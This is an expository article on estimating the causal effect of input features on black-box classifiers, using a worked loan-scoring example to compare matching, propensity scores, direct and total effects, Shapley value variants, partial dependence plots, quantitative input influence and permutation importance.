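# Estimating the Causal Effect of Input Features on a Black-Box Classifier by Intervention and Matching

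## What it means for a feature to cause a classifier's output

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case, such as a loan application or a product review, and returns a label or a score. Many classifiers are black boxes, meaning that outsiders can see the inputs and outputs but not the rule that connects them. One way to explain such a program is to find which input features make a difference to its output. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) defines explanation this way, and warns that a feature can look important only because it correlates with something else that the algorithm responds to. Statisticians who study medicines and social programmes have dealt with the same problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

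Suppose a bank's classifier scores 100 loan applicants. It takes two inputs, D for a degree and J for a stable job, each 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not, and computes

score = 0.2 + 0.1·D + 0.5·J

An outsider would not have this formula. With it in view, though, anyone can check whether a method gets the right answer.

| Applicants | Degree (D) | Stable job (J) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
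| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The 50 applicants with a degree have an average score of (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3) / 50 = 0.70, and the 50 without one have an average of (10 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.30. The difference of 0.40 overstates the effect of a degree. In every row of the table, changing D while holding J fixed changes the score by only 0.10, between 0.8 and 0.7 or between 0.3 and 0.2. The remaining 0.30 arises because 80% of degree holders have a stable job, compared with 20% of the others. A job adds 0.5 to the score, so this gap in employment adds 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30 to the difference between the averages.

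The raw gap is four times too large in the loan example, and in other cases it can even have the wrong sign. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (Yao, Chu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two medicines. Medicine A looks better overall, with 289 of 350 patients recovering, against 273 of 350 on medicine B. Yet B does better among both young patients (81 of 87 recover, against 234 of 270 on A) and older patients (192 of 263, against 55 of 80). A comes out ahead overall only because most of its patients were young, and young patients recover more often whichever medicine they take.

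### Effects as comparisons between outputs

The *treatment feature* is the feature whose effect we want to estimate, and the other features are *covariates*. The *potential outcomes* of an instance are the outputs the classifier would give it under each value of the treatment feature. For applicant i, these are Yᵢ(1), the score with a degree, and Yᵢ(0), the score without one. The *individual effect* is the difference for one applicant, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and the *average effect* is the mean of these differences over all applicants, E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

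Every individual effect in the loan example is 0.10 because the bank's rule adds a separate term for each feature, so the average effect is also 0.10. If the rule were 0.2 + 0.5·J + 0.2·D·J, a degree would raise the output by 0.20 for applicants with a stable job and by nothing for the rest. Half of the applicants have a stable job, so the average effect would still be 0.10, although the effect for each applicant would be either 0.20 or 0.

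A second notation, the *do-operator*, marks the difference between seeing a value and setting it. E[Y | D = 1] is the average score of the people who have a degree, which is 0.70. E[Y | do(D = 1)] is the average score after someone sets D to 1 on all 100 applications and leaves the job entries alone. Half of the applicants have a stable job, so

E[Y | do(D = 1)] = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

E[Y | do(D = 0)] = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

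and the difference between the two is the average effect, 0.10 again. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, pins down where seeing and setting come apart. Seeing D = 1 reweights each group of applicants by the ratio P(D = 1 | J) / P(D = 1), which is how common degrees are in that group relative to how common they are overall. For applicants with a stable job the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and for those without it is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Put those weights into the first line above and it becomes 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.70, the misleading average. Much of the work of estimating effects from records consists of undoing those weights.

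### Confounders and mediators

Degrees and stable jobs go together because of causes in the applicants' lives, not because of the classifier's formula. A *confounder* is a variable that influences both the treatment feature and the output (D ← C → Y). A *mediator* lies on the path from the treatment feature to the output (D → M → Y). A stable job is a confounder if it helped the applicant get the degree, for example because the employer paid for their studies, and a mediator if the degree got the applicant the job.

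The 100 rows would look the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the data which is true. The 0.10 is the direct effect, which is the change in score when only the degree input changes. The total effect would also include any change in score from jobs that people get because of their degrees.

Sometimes an attribute affects a classifier's output only through mediators. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe a bank whose classifier takes only an applicant's annual salary and account balance. Gender is not an input, so there is no gender value to change. But in their example gender influences both salary and balance, so it can still affect who gets a loan.

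### Matching, and what it assumes

*Matching* estimates what would have happened to an instance from a similar instance that has another value of the treatment feature. For a degree holder i, the analyst looks for an applicant j with no degree and the same or nearly the same covariates, and lets j's score stand in for the missing one:

estimated effect for i = Yᵢ − Yⱼ

Matching pairs an applicant who has a degree and a stable job (output 0.8) with one who has only the job (0.7). It pairs an applicant who has only a degree (0.3) with one who has neither (0.2). Both differences are 0.10, and computing them doesn't require running the classifier again. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, uses "matching" more broadly for any method that aims to balance the covariates between the two groups, including weighting.

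Exact pairs run out quickly as covariates multiply. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin that started with 671 treated and 523 untreated people and found only 23 pairs who agreed on all six of its categorical covariates. The *propensity score* is a way round this. It is the probability that an instance has the treatment feature, given its covariates:

e(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x)

In the loan example, the propensity score is 0.8 for applicants with a stable job and 0.2 for those without. In real data, the analyst has to estimate it, usually with a logistic regression. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) proved in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* that, among instances with the same propensity score, the covariates have the same distribution in treated and untreated instances. Two applicants with equal scores may still differ in many ways, but those differences average out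 across many such pairs. An analyst can therefore match on one number instead of dozens of covariates.

One necessary condition is *overlap*, which means that every value of the treatment feature under comparison can occur at every combination of covariates, or 0 < e(x) < 1 for all x. If no applicant without a stable job had a degree, we could not estimate the effect of a degree for such applicants from the records, even with more data of the same kind.

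The condition of *no hidden confounding* requires that, among instances with the same covariates, the value of D carries no further information about the potential outcomes:

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⟂ D | X

Rosenbaum and Rubin call the two conditions together strong ignorability. Suppose that employers do pay for degrees and that the bank's records leave out the job column. The job is then a hidden confounder, and the analyst cannot adjust the figure of 0.40 for it. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Khademi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) points out that observational data alone can neither verify nor contradict the condition that there are no hidden confounders. This condition holds automatically if the records contain every input to a deterministic classifier and the question is about the direct effect, because the covariates then fix both potential outcomes and D carries no further information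 about them.

*Consistency* is the assumption that a feature value means the same thing however it came about. Formally, the output on record for an instance with D = d is its potential outcome under d:

Yᵢ = Yᵢ(d) whenever Dᵢ = d

This often fails, even though it sounds obvious. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding". Some mothers who start continue for three months and others stop sooner; some use a bottle or add other food. Getting a mother to start may therefore lead to a different infant weight than is seen when mothers choose to start.

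For a classifier that takes a table of numbers, consistency is a very weak assumption, because the program computes the same score from a 1 in the degree column whether the applicant earned the degree or an analyst typed the digit. It is a much stronger assumption for a feature such as negative tone in a review, because a writer can produce that tone with open complaint or with sarcasm, and the classifier may well react differently to the two. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* pairs consistency with a second requirement, that the effect on one individual does not depend on what happens to the others. A classifier that scores each application separately meets this requirement, but if the outcome of interest is the loan, a bank that lends to the twenty top-ranked applicants violates it.

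### A classifier can be run twice

Once a patient has taken a drug, no one can observe how that patient would have fared at that moment without it. Stuart, following Holland, calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and Rosenbaum and Rubin describe estimating effects as a missing-data problem for the same reason. The matching methods in the previous pages are all ways to make a reasonable guess at the missing outcome.

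With a classifier the gap is often not permanent at all. An analyst with *query access*, the ability to run the classifier on inputs of one's own choosing, can copy an application, change D from 1 to 0, run the program again and subtract. For an applicant with a degree and a stable job, that gives 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.10. Hidden confounders drop out of the problem, since every other input is literally the same in both runs. In one respect this beats even a randomised trial, which makes two groups of people alike only on average and cannot reveal the effect on any one of them. (If the program's output varies from run to run, the analyst has to average over several.)

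Researchers do not always intervene on a model when they can. In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) assume they can probe the model with any input, but they estimate effects from a sample of inputs and outputs, using six weighting methods designed for data on people. They tested the methods on a neural network trained on data in which only three of twelve features determine the class. All six methods found significant effects for those three features, but their estimates for the first ranged from 0.62 to 2.53. Changing that feature and running the network again would have measured its direct effect and would not have required choosing a weighting method.

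### When matching is still needed

A journalist or an outside auditor may be unable to query a classifier, because the vendor refuses access or has retired the model, and may have only *logged predictions*, a record of past inputs and outputs. COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is one example. *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction* (Khademi and Honavar, 2019) analysed 3,373 COMPAS predictions from 2013 and 2014, which the news organisation ProPublica had processed. Khademi and Honavar matched African American defendants with white defendants whose other recorded attributes were similar, using four variants of matching. In the variant they judged best, the odds of being predicted to reoffend were 1.87 times as high for the African American defendants. All four estimates pointed in the same direction, but only two were statistically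 significant, so the results do not fully support the paper's claim of strong evidence of racial bias.

Matching also has a use where the analyst can run the classifier as often as desired but has no way to set the feature. A *concept*, such as the tone of a review or its verdict on a restaurant's ambiance, is something a person can name in the input, yet it is not an input variable. There is no ambiance column to flip. Someone would have to rewrite the review, and a rewrite that makes the room gloomier may also make the food sound worse. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, note that a true counterfactual would require the complete process that generated the text, which nobody has for real reviews. So they approximate. Either a language model rewrites the review, or the analyst finds an existing review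 that differs in ambiance and resembles the original in the other relevant concepts. In both cases the estimated effect for the review x is

f(x̃) − f(x)

where f is the classifier and x̃ is the stand-in. The language model's rewrites did very well in their tests, so the case for matching is partly one of cost: by their measurements it is up to 1,000 times faster.

Analysts can set some features that they perhaps should not. A program will score any input in the right format, including a 19-year-old applicant with twenty years in the same job. The score correctly reflects the program's rule, but it may be a poor guide to how the program treats actual applicants, because nobody like that will ever apply and the training data probably had no such case. Gat and colleagues note that methods that modify inputs tend to produce implausible ones unless the researcher controls the changes carefully.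 Matching compares only instances that really occurred, so it cannot estimate an effect where no comparable instance exists. It also excludes the strange inputs that a developer looking for bugs may want to test.

### Origins

Researchers were already using matching by the 1940s, according to Stuart, but the theory dates from work by Cochran and Rubin in the 1970s. Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced the propensity score in 1983. Matching came to be applied to classifiers largely through the study of discrimination. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, compared people in records of past decisions with their nearest neighbours inside and outside a protected group. Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, added propensity weights and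 allowed for a decision maker that was "human or automated". By 2019 Khademi and colleagues were applying matching explicitly to algorithmic decisions, and the COMPAS analysis followed that year. Separately, in work on text, *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification* (2020) built on a method Paul published in 2017. Alvarez and Ruggieri still use nearest neighbours in their 2025 work on classifier decisions, but they look for a complainant's comparators near a counterfactual version of that person, whose salary and balance have changed along with gender.

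## Choosing which effect to estimate

The gap of 0.40 between applicants with and without a degree overstates the direct effect, but it may be the right answer to another question. Suppose that a degree helps people get stable jobs and that nothing confounds the two. If everyone without a degree got one, the share of them with a stable job would rise from 20% to 80%, and their average score would go up by

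0.1 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.40

This is the total effect, while the direct effect is still 0.10.

Now suppose the job came first and the employer paid for the degree. Getting a degree then changes nothing else on the application, so the total effect is also 0.10. The same is true if wealthy parents help their children get both the degree and the job.

| What happened in the applicants' lives | Direct effect | Total effect |
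|---|---|---|
| The degree led to the job | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| The job led to the degree | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Family wealth led to both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All three histories produce the same 100 rows, and more rows of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Some methods try to infer causal effects from a table alone. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, trained a neural network on synthetic tables with known causal structure to predict from a new table how much intervening on each column would change the outcome. The network did well on many kinds of simulated data. But *FADO* also shows that when several causal structures fit a table equally well, the best such a network can do is average over them, giving more weight to structures that were common in training. A method that gave equal weight to "degree first" and "job first" would report a total effect of 0.25 for the loan table,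 which is wrong under either order. The causal order has to come from outside the table, for example from the dates when people graduated and were hired.

### Inputs and the things they record

Researchers disagree about which effect explains a model, and most of the argument has been about *Shapley values*, which split the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. The method starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. It then averages each feature's credit over all possible orders. The dispute is about which values the model should receive for the features not yet revealed.

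Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate a real-world feature from the input that records it. An applicant's degree is a fact about her life, while D is a number in a file. Normally the two agree, but an analyst can change the number and leave the life alone. No other number in the file moves when that happens, so the unrevealed inputs should keep their ordinary distribution:

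E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

Here T is the set of revealed features. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. It doesn't require knowing whether one input causes another, such as whether degrees lead to jobs.

The main example Janzing and colleagues give is a program that returns its first input and ignores its second. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half of the time. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. If the analyst fills in unrevealed inputs with the values that usually accompany the revealed ones, the second input gets a share of 0.25, half of the total, although the program never uses it. If the analyst instead draws unrevealed inputs from their ordinary distribution, regardless of the revealed values, the second input's share is 0. Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments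 on linear models, in which their version came closer to the true contributions. However, they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is a direct-effect measure, so the experiments could not have favoured total effects.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between inputs and real-world features. They let a change in one feature carry over to the features it influences, because otherwise a root cause such as a genetic marker gets no credit for its effects through other features. One of their examples is a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The kind of Shapley values that Janzing's group defends explain both predictions almost identically, mostly by temperature.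 But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December, and causal Shapley values also give the season some credit.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use the causal order differently. They average only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects, so a root cause collects everything that follows from it. The loan example shows how far the three versions can differ. An applicant with a degree and a stable job scores 0.80, which is 0.30 above the average. If the degree led to the job, the 0.30 divides as follows:

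| Version | Share for the degree | Share for the job |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Asymmetric | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The 0.05 is half the direct effect and the 0.20 is half the total effect, because the comparison is with the average applicant and half of all applicants have a degree. The causal version is midway between 0.05 and 0.20.

Asymmetric values are sensitive to the order the analyst declares for the inputs, even when neither input influences the other. Heskes and colleagues consider a program that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a share of ¼. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric shares become 0 and ½.

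None of these shares is itself an effect. Attribution divides the credit for one prediction, whereas an average effect describes what a change does across a population, as *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) explains. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) divides credit differently, counting only what a feature adds to what it inherits from its causes. If we again assume that the degree came first, one version of this measure attributes 0.04 of the variance in the loan scores (0.08) to the degree and 0.04 to the job.

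The two camps can both be right, because they describe different causal systems. Frye and colleagues remark that Janzing's group treats the prediction process as the causal system, while they themselves want to include the causal structure of the data. The case for total effects as explanations rests largely on theories of how people assign causes, and Heskes and colleagues say that user studies still have to confirm that their causal Shapley values suit practitioners.

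Estimating total effects also requires more knowledge. The software described in *shapr* (2025) computes causal and asymmetric values, but the user must supply at least a partial causal order. For causal values, the user must also specify which groups of features are confounded. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead estimates the strength of causal links from data, so the problem of the three histories arises again.

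When the treatment feature is a concept, its direct effect depends on which other concepts the analyst lists. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) considers how looking young affects a classifier of face photographs. If "young" is the only concept on the list, its whole effect counts as direct. If the analyst adds grey hair and glasses, part of the effect becomes indirect, and if the list includes every visible sign of age, the direct effect is zero. The total effect is the same in each case. This is a minor problem for the loan classifier, whose inputs are fixed by the program, but a serious one for text and images, where someone has to draw up the list.

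### Debugging, auditing and advising

A developer who wants to know what the program does with its degree column needs the direct effect. Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with rankings from the inputs-only version of Shapley values than with rankings from a version that spreads credit over correlated features.

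Chen and colleagues offer this estimate to applicants who want to know what they would have to change to get a loan. It is useful to someone whose degree was left off the form by mistake, since correcting the form adds 0.10 to her score. But someone deciding whether to go to university needs the total effect. If degrees lead to jobs, she can expect her score to rise by 0.40 on average, so 0.10 would be far too low. The experiment could not measure this difference because it changed features in the file and left the rest alone.

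Auditing is harder, because the auditor must first decide which routes of influence are acceptable. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of college admissions. In the fair set, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the other set, the rates were 64% and 36%, and unrecorded referrals also favoured men. They trained a classifier on each set and computed asymmetric values with department placed before gender. Gender's share vanished only for the classifier trained on the fair set. Changing the gender input while holding department and test score fixed should also distinguish the two classifiers. The total effect would not, because it is large in both. But an auditor who thinks that the choice of department results from discrimination would still want the total effect.

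The direct effect of a sensitive attribute is useless to an auditor if the attribute is not an input to the model, like gender at the bank that Alvarez and Ruggieri describe. The effect is then zero by definition, so a bank could pass the test by removing the attribute from the inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the same choice in fairness work, between crediting only the features that the model uses and also crediting features correlated with them. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body-mass index, and the version that also credits correlated features still assigned the index some importance. They suggest using this to detect reliance on an excluded attribute. Such a result can be a reason for suspicion, but correlation alone does not establish that the attribute influenced the inputs.

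Scientists often want to estimate a feature's effect on the real outcome rather than on any program's output. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Spreading credit over correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than crediting only the genes the model used, because the model tended to use one gene from a correlated group and drop the others.

### When a partial dependence plot describes the world

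A *partial dependence plot* is a common picture of what a model does with one feature. The analyst sets the feature to the same value in every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. (With query access this takes only repeated runs.) For a model g, a treatment feature S and covariates C, the plotted value is

g_S(x_S) = ∫ g(x_S, x_C) dP(x_C)

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this is the same formula as Pearl's *back-door adjustment*, which gives the effect of an intervention in the world:

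E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | x_S, x_C] dP(x_C)

The two formulas coincide when g equals the expected outcome given the features. But the second is valid only if the covariates meet the *back-door criterion*, which requires that no covariate be a consequence of the treatment feature and that together the covariates block every path that starts with an arrow into the treatment feature, such as degree ← family wealth → job → score.

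For the loan classifier, the plot has two points, 0.45 without a degree and 0.55 with one. The difference of 0.10 is always the average direct effect. If the job came first, it is also the total effect, because the job column then blocks the only back-door path. If the degree led to the job, the back-door criterion fails because the job is a consequence of the treatment feature. Averaging over the job then leaves out the effect of 0.30 that runs through employment.

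Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal interpretation: a model that predicts well, enough domain knowledge to check the back-door criterion, and a suitable plot. The first matters when the question is about repayment. An analyst who asks only about the bank's score can skip it, because the program under study is then g itself.

In Zhao and Hastie's housing example, distance from Boston's employment centres has direct and total effects on house prices with opposite signs. Across 506 districts, prices rise with distance. They take this rise to be the total effect, since location is unlikely to be a consequence of the other variables. When they varied the distance given to a random forest and held the other attributes fixed, the predicted price fell with distance, mostly very close to the centres. A plausible explanation is that people like to live near work but dislike the crime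 there. The conclusion depends on causal assumptions that Zhao and Hastie describe as their own subjective judgment.

### Explanatory causal effects

If the question is about direct effects, an analyst can avoid most of the causal graph. Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, define the *explanatory causal effect* (ECE) of a feature Xᵢ as

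ECE(Xᵢ, Y | x′) = P(Y = 1 | do(Xᵢ = 1), do(X′ = x′)) − P(Y = 1 | do(Xᵢ = 0), do(X′ = x′))

where X′ stands for all the other features and x′ for the values at which the analyst holds them. This is a *controlled direct effect*: one feature changes and everything else stays at chosen values. If we read the loan score as a probability of approval, the ECE of a degree is 0.10 with or without a stable job. The average ECE weights such differences by how common each combination of the output's other direct causes is. Here it is 0.10 too.

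The usual obstacle to estimating causal effects from records is that different graphs can imply the same pattern of dependence. A → B → C, its reverse, and A ← B → C are one example, and the direction of the link between degree and job is another. But the output of a classifier comes last and influences none of the features. Any feature with a direct link to it must therefore be a cause, whatever the arrows among the features look like. Once the direct causes have fixed values, no other feature makes a difference. Li and colleagues prove that the ECE of a direct cause equals an ordinary difference in conditional probabilities,

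P(Y = 1 | Xᵢ = 1, p′) − P(Y = 1 | Xᵢ = 0, p′)

where p′ gives the values of the other direct causes, and that the ECE of every other feature is zero. Finding the neighbours of one variable is also far cheaper than finding the whole graph, and is feasible with a few thousand variables.

The proof assumes that the features and the output are binary and that three conditions hold. The *Markov condition* is that each variable, once its direct causes are fixed, is independent of everything except its consequences. *Causal sufficiency* means that the records include every common cause of any two recorded variables. *Faithfulness* means that every independence in the data reflects the graph and not a coincidence. Faithfulness fails in the example of the program whose two inputs are always equal, because either column predicts the output perfectly and the records cannot reveal which one the program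 uses.

Li and colleagues applied the method to a random forest that predicts high income from US census data. The largest average effects were 0.382 for being married, 0.322 for a college education and −0.262 for being under 30. They defend these estimates on the grounds that the features look sensible and overlap with those picked out by other importance measures. This is weak support because those measures are not causal. They explain the effect of being married by saying that marriage indicates a stable job and a good salary. If so, the forest uses marriage as a stand-in for employment, and we cannot tell from the 0.382 whether marrying raises anyone's pay.

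According to *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by much the same group, a direct effect on a model's output does reveal a direct cause in the world if the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, no feature is a consequence of the outcome, and no direct cause is missing from the records. The result also assumes faithfulness. In simulations that met these conditions, agreement between the true direct causes and the features with non-zero effects was mostly above 93%. It fell to between 69% and 86% when some direct causes were missing and no recorded feature stood in for them.

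Accurate predictions do not guarantee that the features with the largest effects on a model's output are direct causes of the real outcome. On simulated car-insurance data, Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest that were both 98.6% accurate. The six features with the largest effects in the regression were all direct causes of the cost of a claim, but only three of the top six in the forest were. This approach assigns indirect causes an effect of zero even when all the conditions hold, so it would miss the effect of a degree that influences the outcome only through employment.

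### What to write down before estimating

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that most attribution methods have a causal meaning only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Four choices, written down in advance, prevent most of the confusion. Here they are for two people with different questions about the loan classifier:

| | Developer checking the program | Applicant considering university |
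|---|---|---|
| Which change | D goes from 0 to 1 in the file | She completes a degree |
| Which output | The score | The score when she next applies |
| Which population | All 100 applicants | Applicants without a degree |
| What may vary | Nothing else | Employment |
| Answer | 0.10 | 0.40 if degrees lead to jobs, otherwise 0.10 |

The choice of output matters even when we change only the file. If the bank approves every score of 0.75 or more, changing D from 0 to 1 turns a refusal into an approval for everyone with a stable job and nobody else, so the average effect on approval is 0.50. With a threshold of 0.5, a degree has no direct effect on approval.

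Under the bank's actual rule, a degree adds 0.10 for everybody, so the direct effect is the same whichever population we average over. Under the alternative rule 0.2 + 0.5·J + 0.2·D·J, a degree helps only applicants with a stable job, and the average direct effect is 0.10 over all applicants, 0.16 over those with a degree and 0.04 over those without one.

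## Changing the input and running the classifier again

With query access, measuring the direct effect for an instance i takes two runs, one with the treatment feature at 1 and one with it at 0, and the same covariates xᵢ in both:

τᵢ = f(1, xᵢ) − f(0, xᵢ)

The average direct effect is the mean over the n instances:

τ̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(1, xᵢ) − f(0, xᵢ)]

One output of each pair is usually already recorded, so the loan example needs only 100 new runs. The individual differences are worth keeping because opposite effects can cancel out in the mean. If a degree added 0.10 to the score of applicants with a stable job and subtracted 0.10 from everyone else's, the average effect over these 100 people would be zero, even though the degree changed every score.

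For a numerical feature such as age, which has no natural 0 and 1, the analyst can pick two values, say 30 and 40, or run the classifier on each application at a range of ages and plot the outputs as a curve. Each applicant's curve is called an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve, and the average of these curves is the partial dependence plot.

### Random replacement values

For a feature such as occupation, no single value is the obvious one to compare with. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, get round this by drawing the replacement at random from the values in the data. They define the *Quantitative Input Influence* (QII) of feature i as

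ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Here X is the original input, Uᵢ is the value of feature i in a random instance, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is X with feature i set to that value. The analyst chooses Q, the *quantity of interest*, which can be one applicant's chance of approval, the approval rate of a group, or the gap in approval rates between two groups.

An applicant with a degree and a stable job scores 0.80. Half of the random draws give her D = 1 and half give her D = 0, so her expected score after replacement is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75, and the influence of her degree is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. This is half the direct effect, because half of the draws leave D unchanged. The influence therefore depends on the other applicants as well as on the program. If 90% of them had degrees, the influence of hers would be 0.01.

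The same calculation gives −0.05 for an applicant without a degree. The positive and negative values cancel over all 100 applicants, so the influence of a degree on the average score is zero. To rank features, Datta and colleagues instead average the probability that the replacement changes an individual's decision. Suppose the bank approves scores of 0.75 or more. A new value of D can then change the decision only for the 50 applicants with a stable job, and it does so in half of the draws, so the average probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average direct effect on approval is 0.50, twice as large for the same reason as before.

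Trying every replacement on every instance takes n² runs, but a random sample of them is enough. To get within ε of the right answer with probability 1 − δ, the analyst needs about

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

draws, however large the dataset is. An error below 0.01 with 95% probability takes about 18,400. Datta and colleagues used 37,000 and needed roughly a second for three of their four classifiers. The fourth, a support vector machine that was slow to run, took over five minutes.

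In their main comparison with ordinary statistics, they trained classifiers on two datasets. One was US census data, with high income as the label, and the other was a survey of young Americans, with a history of arrest as the label. They trained each classifier once with gender among the inputs and once without, and measured how strongly its predictions correlated with gender. These are four of the eight pairs:

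| Classifier | Correlation, gender an input | Correlation, gender left out | QII, gender an input | QII, gender left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Income, decision tree | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.149 | 0 |

Removing gender changed the correlation by no more than 0.013 in any of the eight pairs, and in some the correlation went up. Someone who had only the correlations could not have told which classifiers used gender. The zeros in the last column hold by definition. Datta and colleagues ran a better test of the measure by planting a known amount of discrimination. They assigned people random ZIP codes and, in some ZIP codes, refused every member of a protected group. The influence of gender rose almost linearly with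 the share of such ZIP codes.

Measuring Quantitative Input Influence (QII) on the gap in outcomes between groups can help an auditor when the sensitive attribute has little or no direct effect. In the income classifier, marital status influenced the gap between men and women more than any other input, including sex.

Changing one feature at a time often leaves the classification unchanged. Among 19,537 people in the census data, more than half had no feature whose replacement could change their classification. The same can happen in the loan example. With a threshold of 0.75, an applicant with neither a degree nor a job scores 0.2. A degree alone would raise her score to 0.3 and a job alone to 0.7, but both together would raise it to 0.8, enough for approval. Datta and colleagues therefore also replace sets of features at once, copying the whole set from one random instance. In 40% of draws,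 this applicant would receive both a degree and a job, so her chance of approval would rise from 0 to 0.40. They then use Shapley values to divide this joint influence among the features.

### Inputs unlike any in the training data

Random replacement breaks the correlation between features. In the loan records, 20 of the 100 applicants have a degree or a stable job but not both. Once D takes random values, it is independent of J, and on average 50 of the 100 applications are of this mixed kind. This does no harm here, because the bank's formula is the same for every application. But other models may behave differently on unrealistic inputs than on real ones. If a medical model takes sex and pregnancy as inputs, for example, replacing pregnancy at random would mean running it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features*.

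Hooker and Mentch studied *permutation importance*, a close relative of QII that measures how much less accurate a model's predictions become when one feature's values are shuffled among the instances. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features. Five of the features had a weight of 1, so they should have been equally important. Two of these five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the other three were independent. Linear regression ranked all five equally, but random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all ten features were independent, every kind of model ranked them correctly. The misranking thus requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that is common in practice.

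A smaller simulation shows where the extra importance comes from. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 points with two correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. The forests' predictions followed the relevant feature where there were data. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions depended on both, because a forest predicts by averaging training points and the closest ones could be reached by changing either feature. Shuffling moves many instances into these corners, which makes the irrelevant feature look important. Neural networks had a different problem in the corners, where 100 networks trained on similar data disagreed far more than they did elsewhere.

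This is an error if the importance scores are meant to reflect the formula that generated the data, which is what Hooker and Mentch compare them with. But the forest does respond to the irrelevant feature in the corners, and that response matters to a developer looking for bugs, though not to an auditor interested only in actual applicants.

One remedy is to shuffle the column and train a new model, so that every prediction stays within the range of the training data. Hooker and Mentch tried this on hourly bike rental records with 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining. However, retraining measures how well a model could do without the feature, not how the existing model uses it. An outsider studying a black box also normally cannot retrain it.

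Another remedy is to draw the replacement from instances with similar covariates. In the loan example, an applicant with a stable job would then receive D = 1 in 80% of draws. For an applicant with both a degree and a stable job, the influence of the degree would fall from 0.05 to 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.02, although the program is the same. Hooker and Mentch found this shrinkage in all the alternatives they tried, with a feature appearing less important relative to its weight the more it correlates with others.

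For estimating an effect, it is simpler to keep the plain difference f(1, x) − f(0, x) and average it only over instances whose altered version resembles something in the data, which is a check for overlap. Each of these instances should appear at both values of the feature. Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging only the realistic stretches of ICE curves, because different instances then contribute at different points, and a change along the averaged curve may come from differences in their other features.

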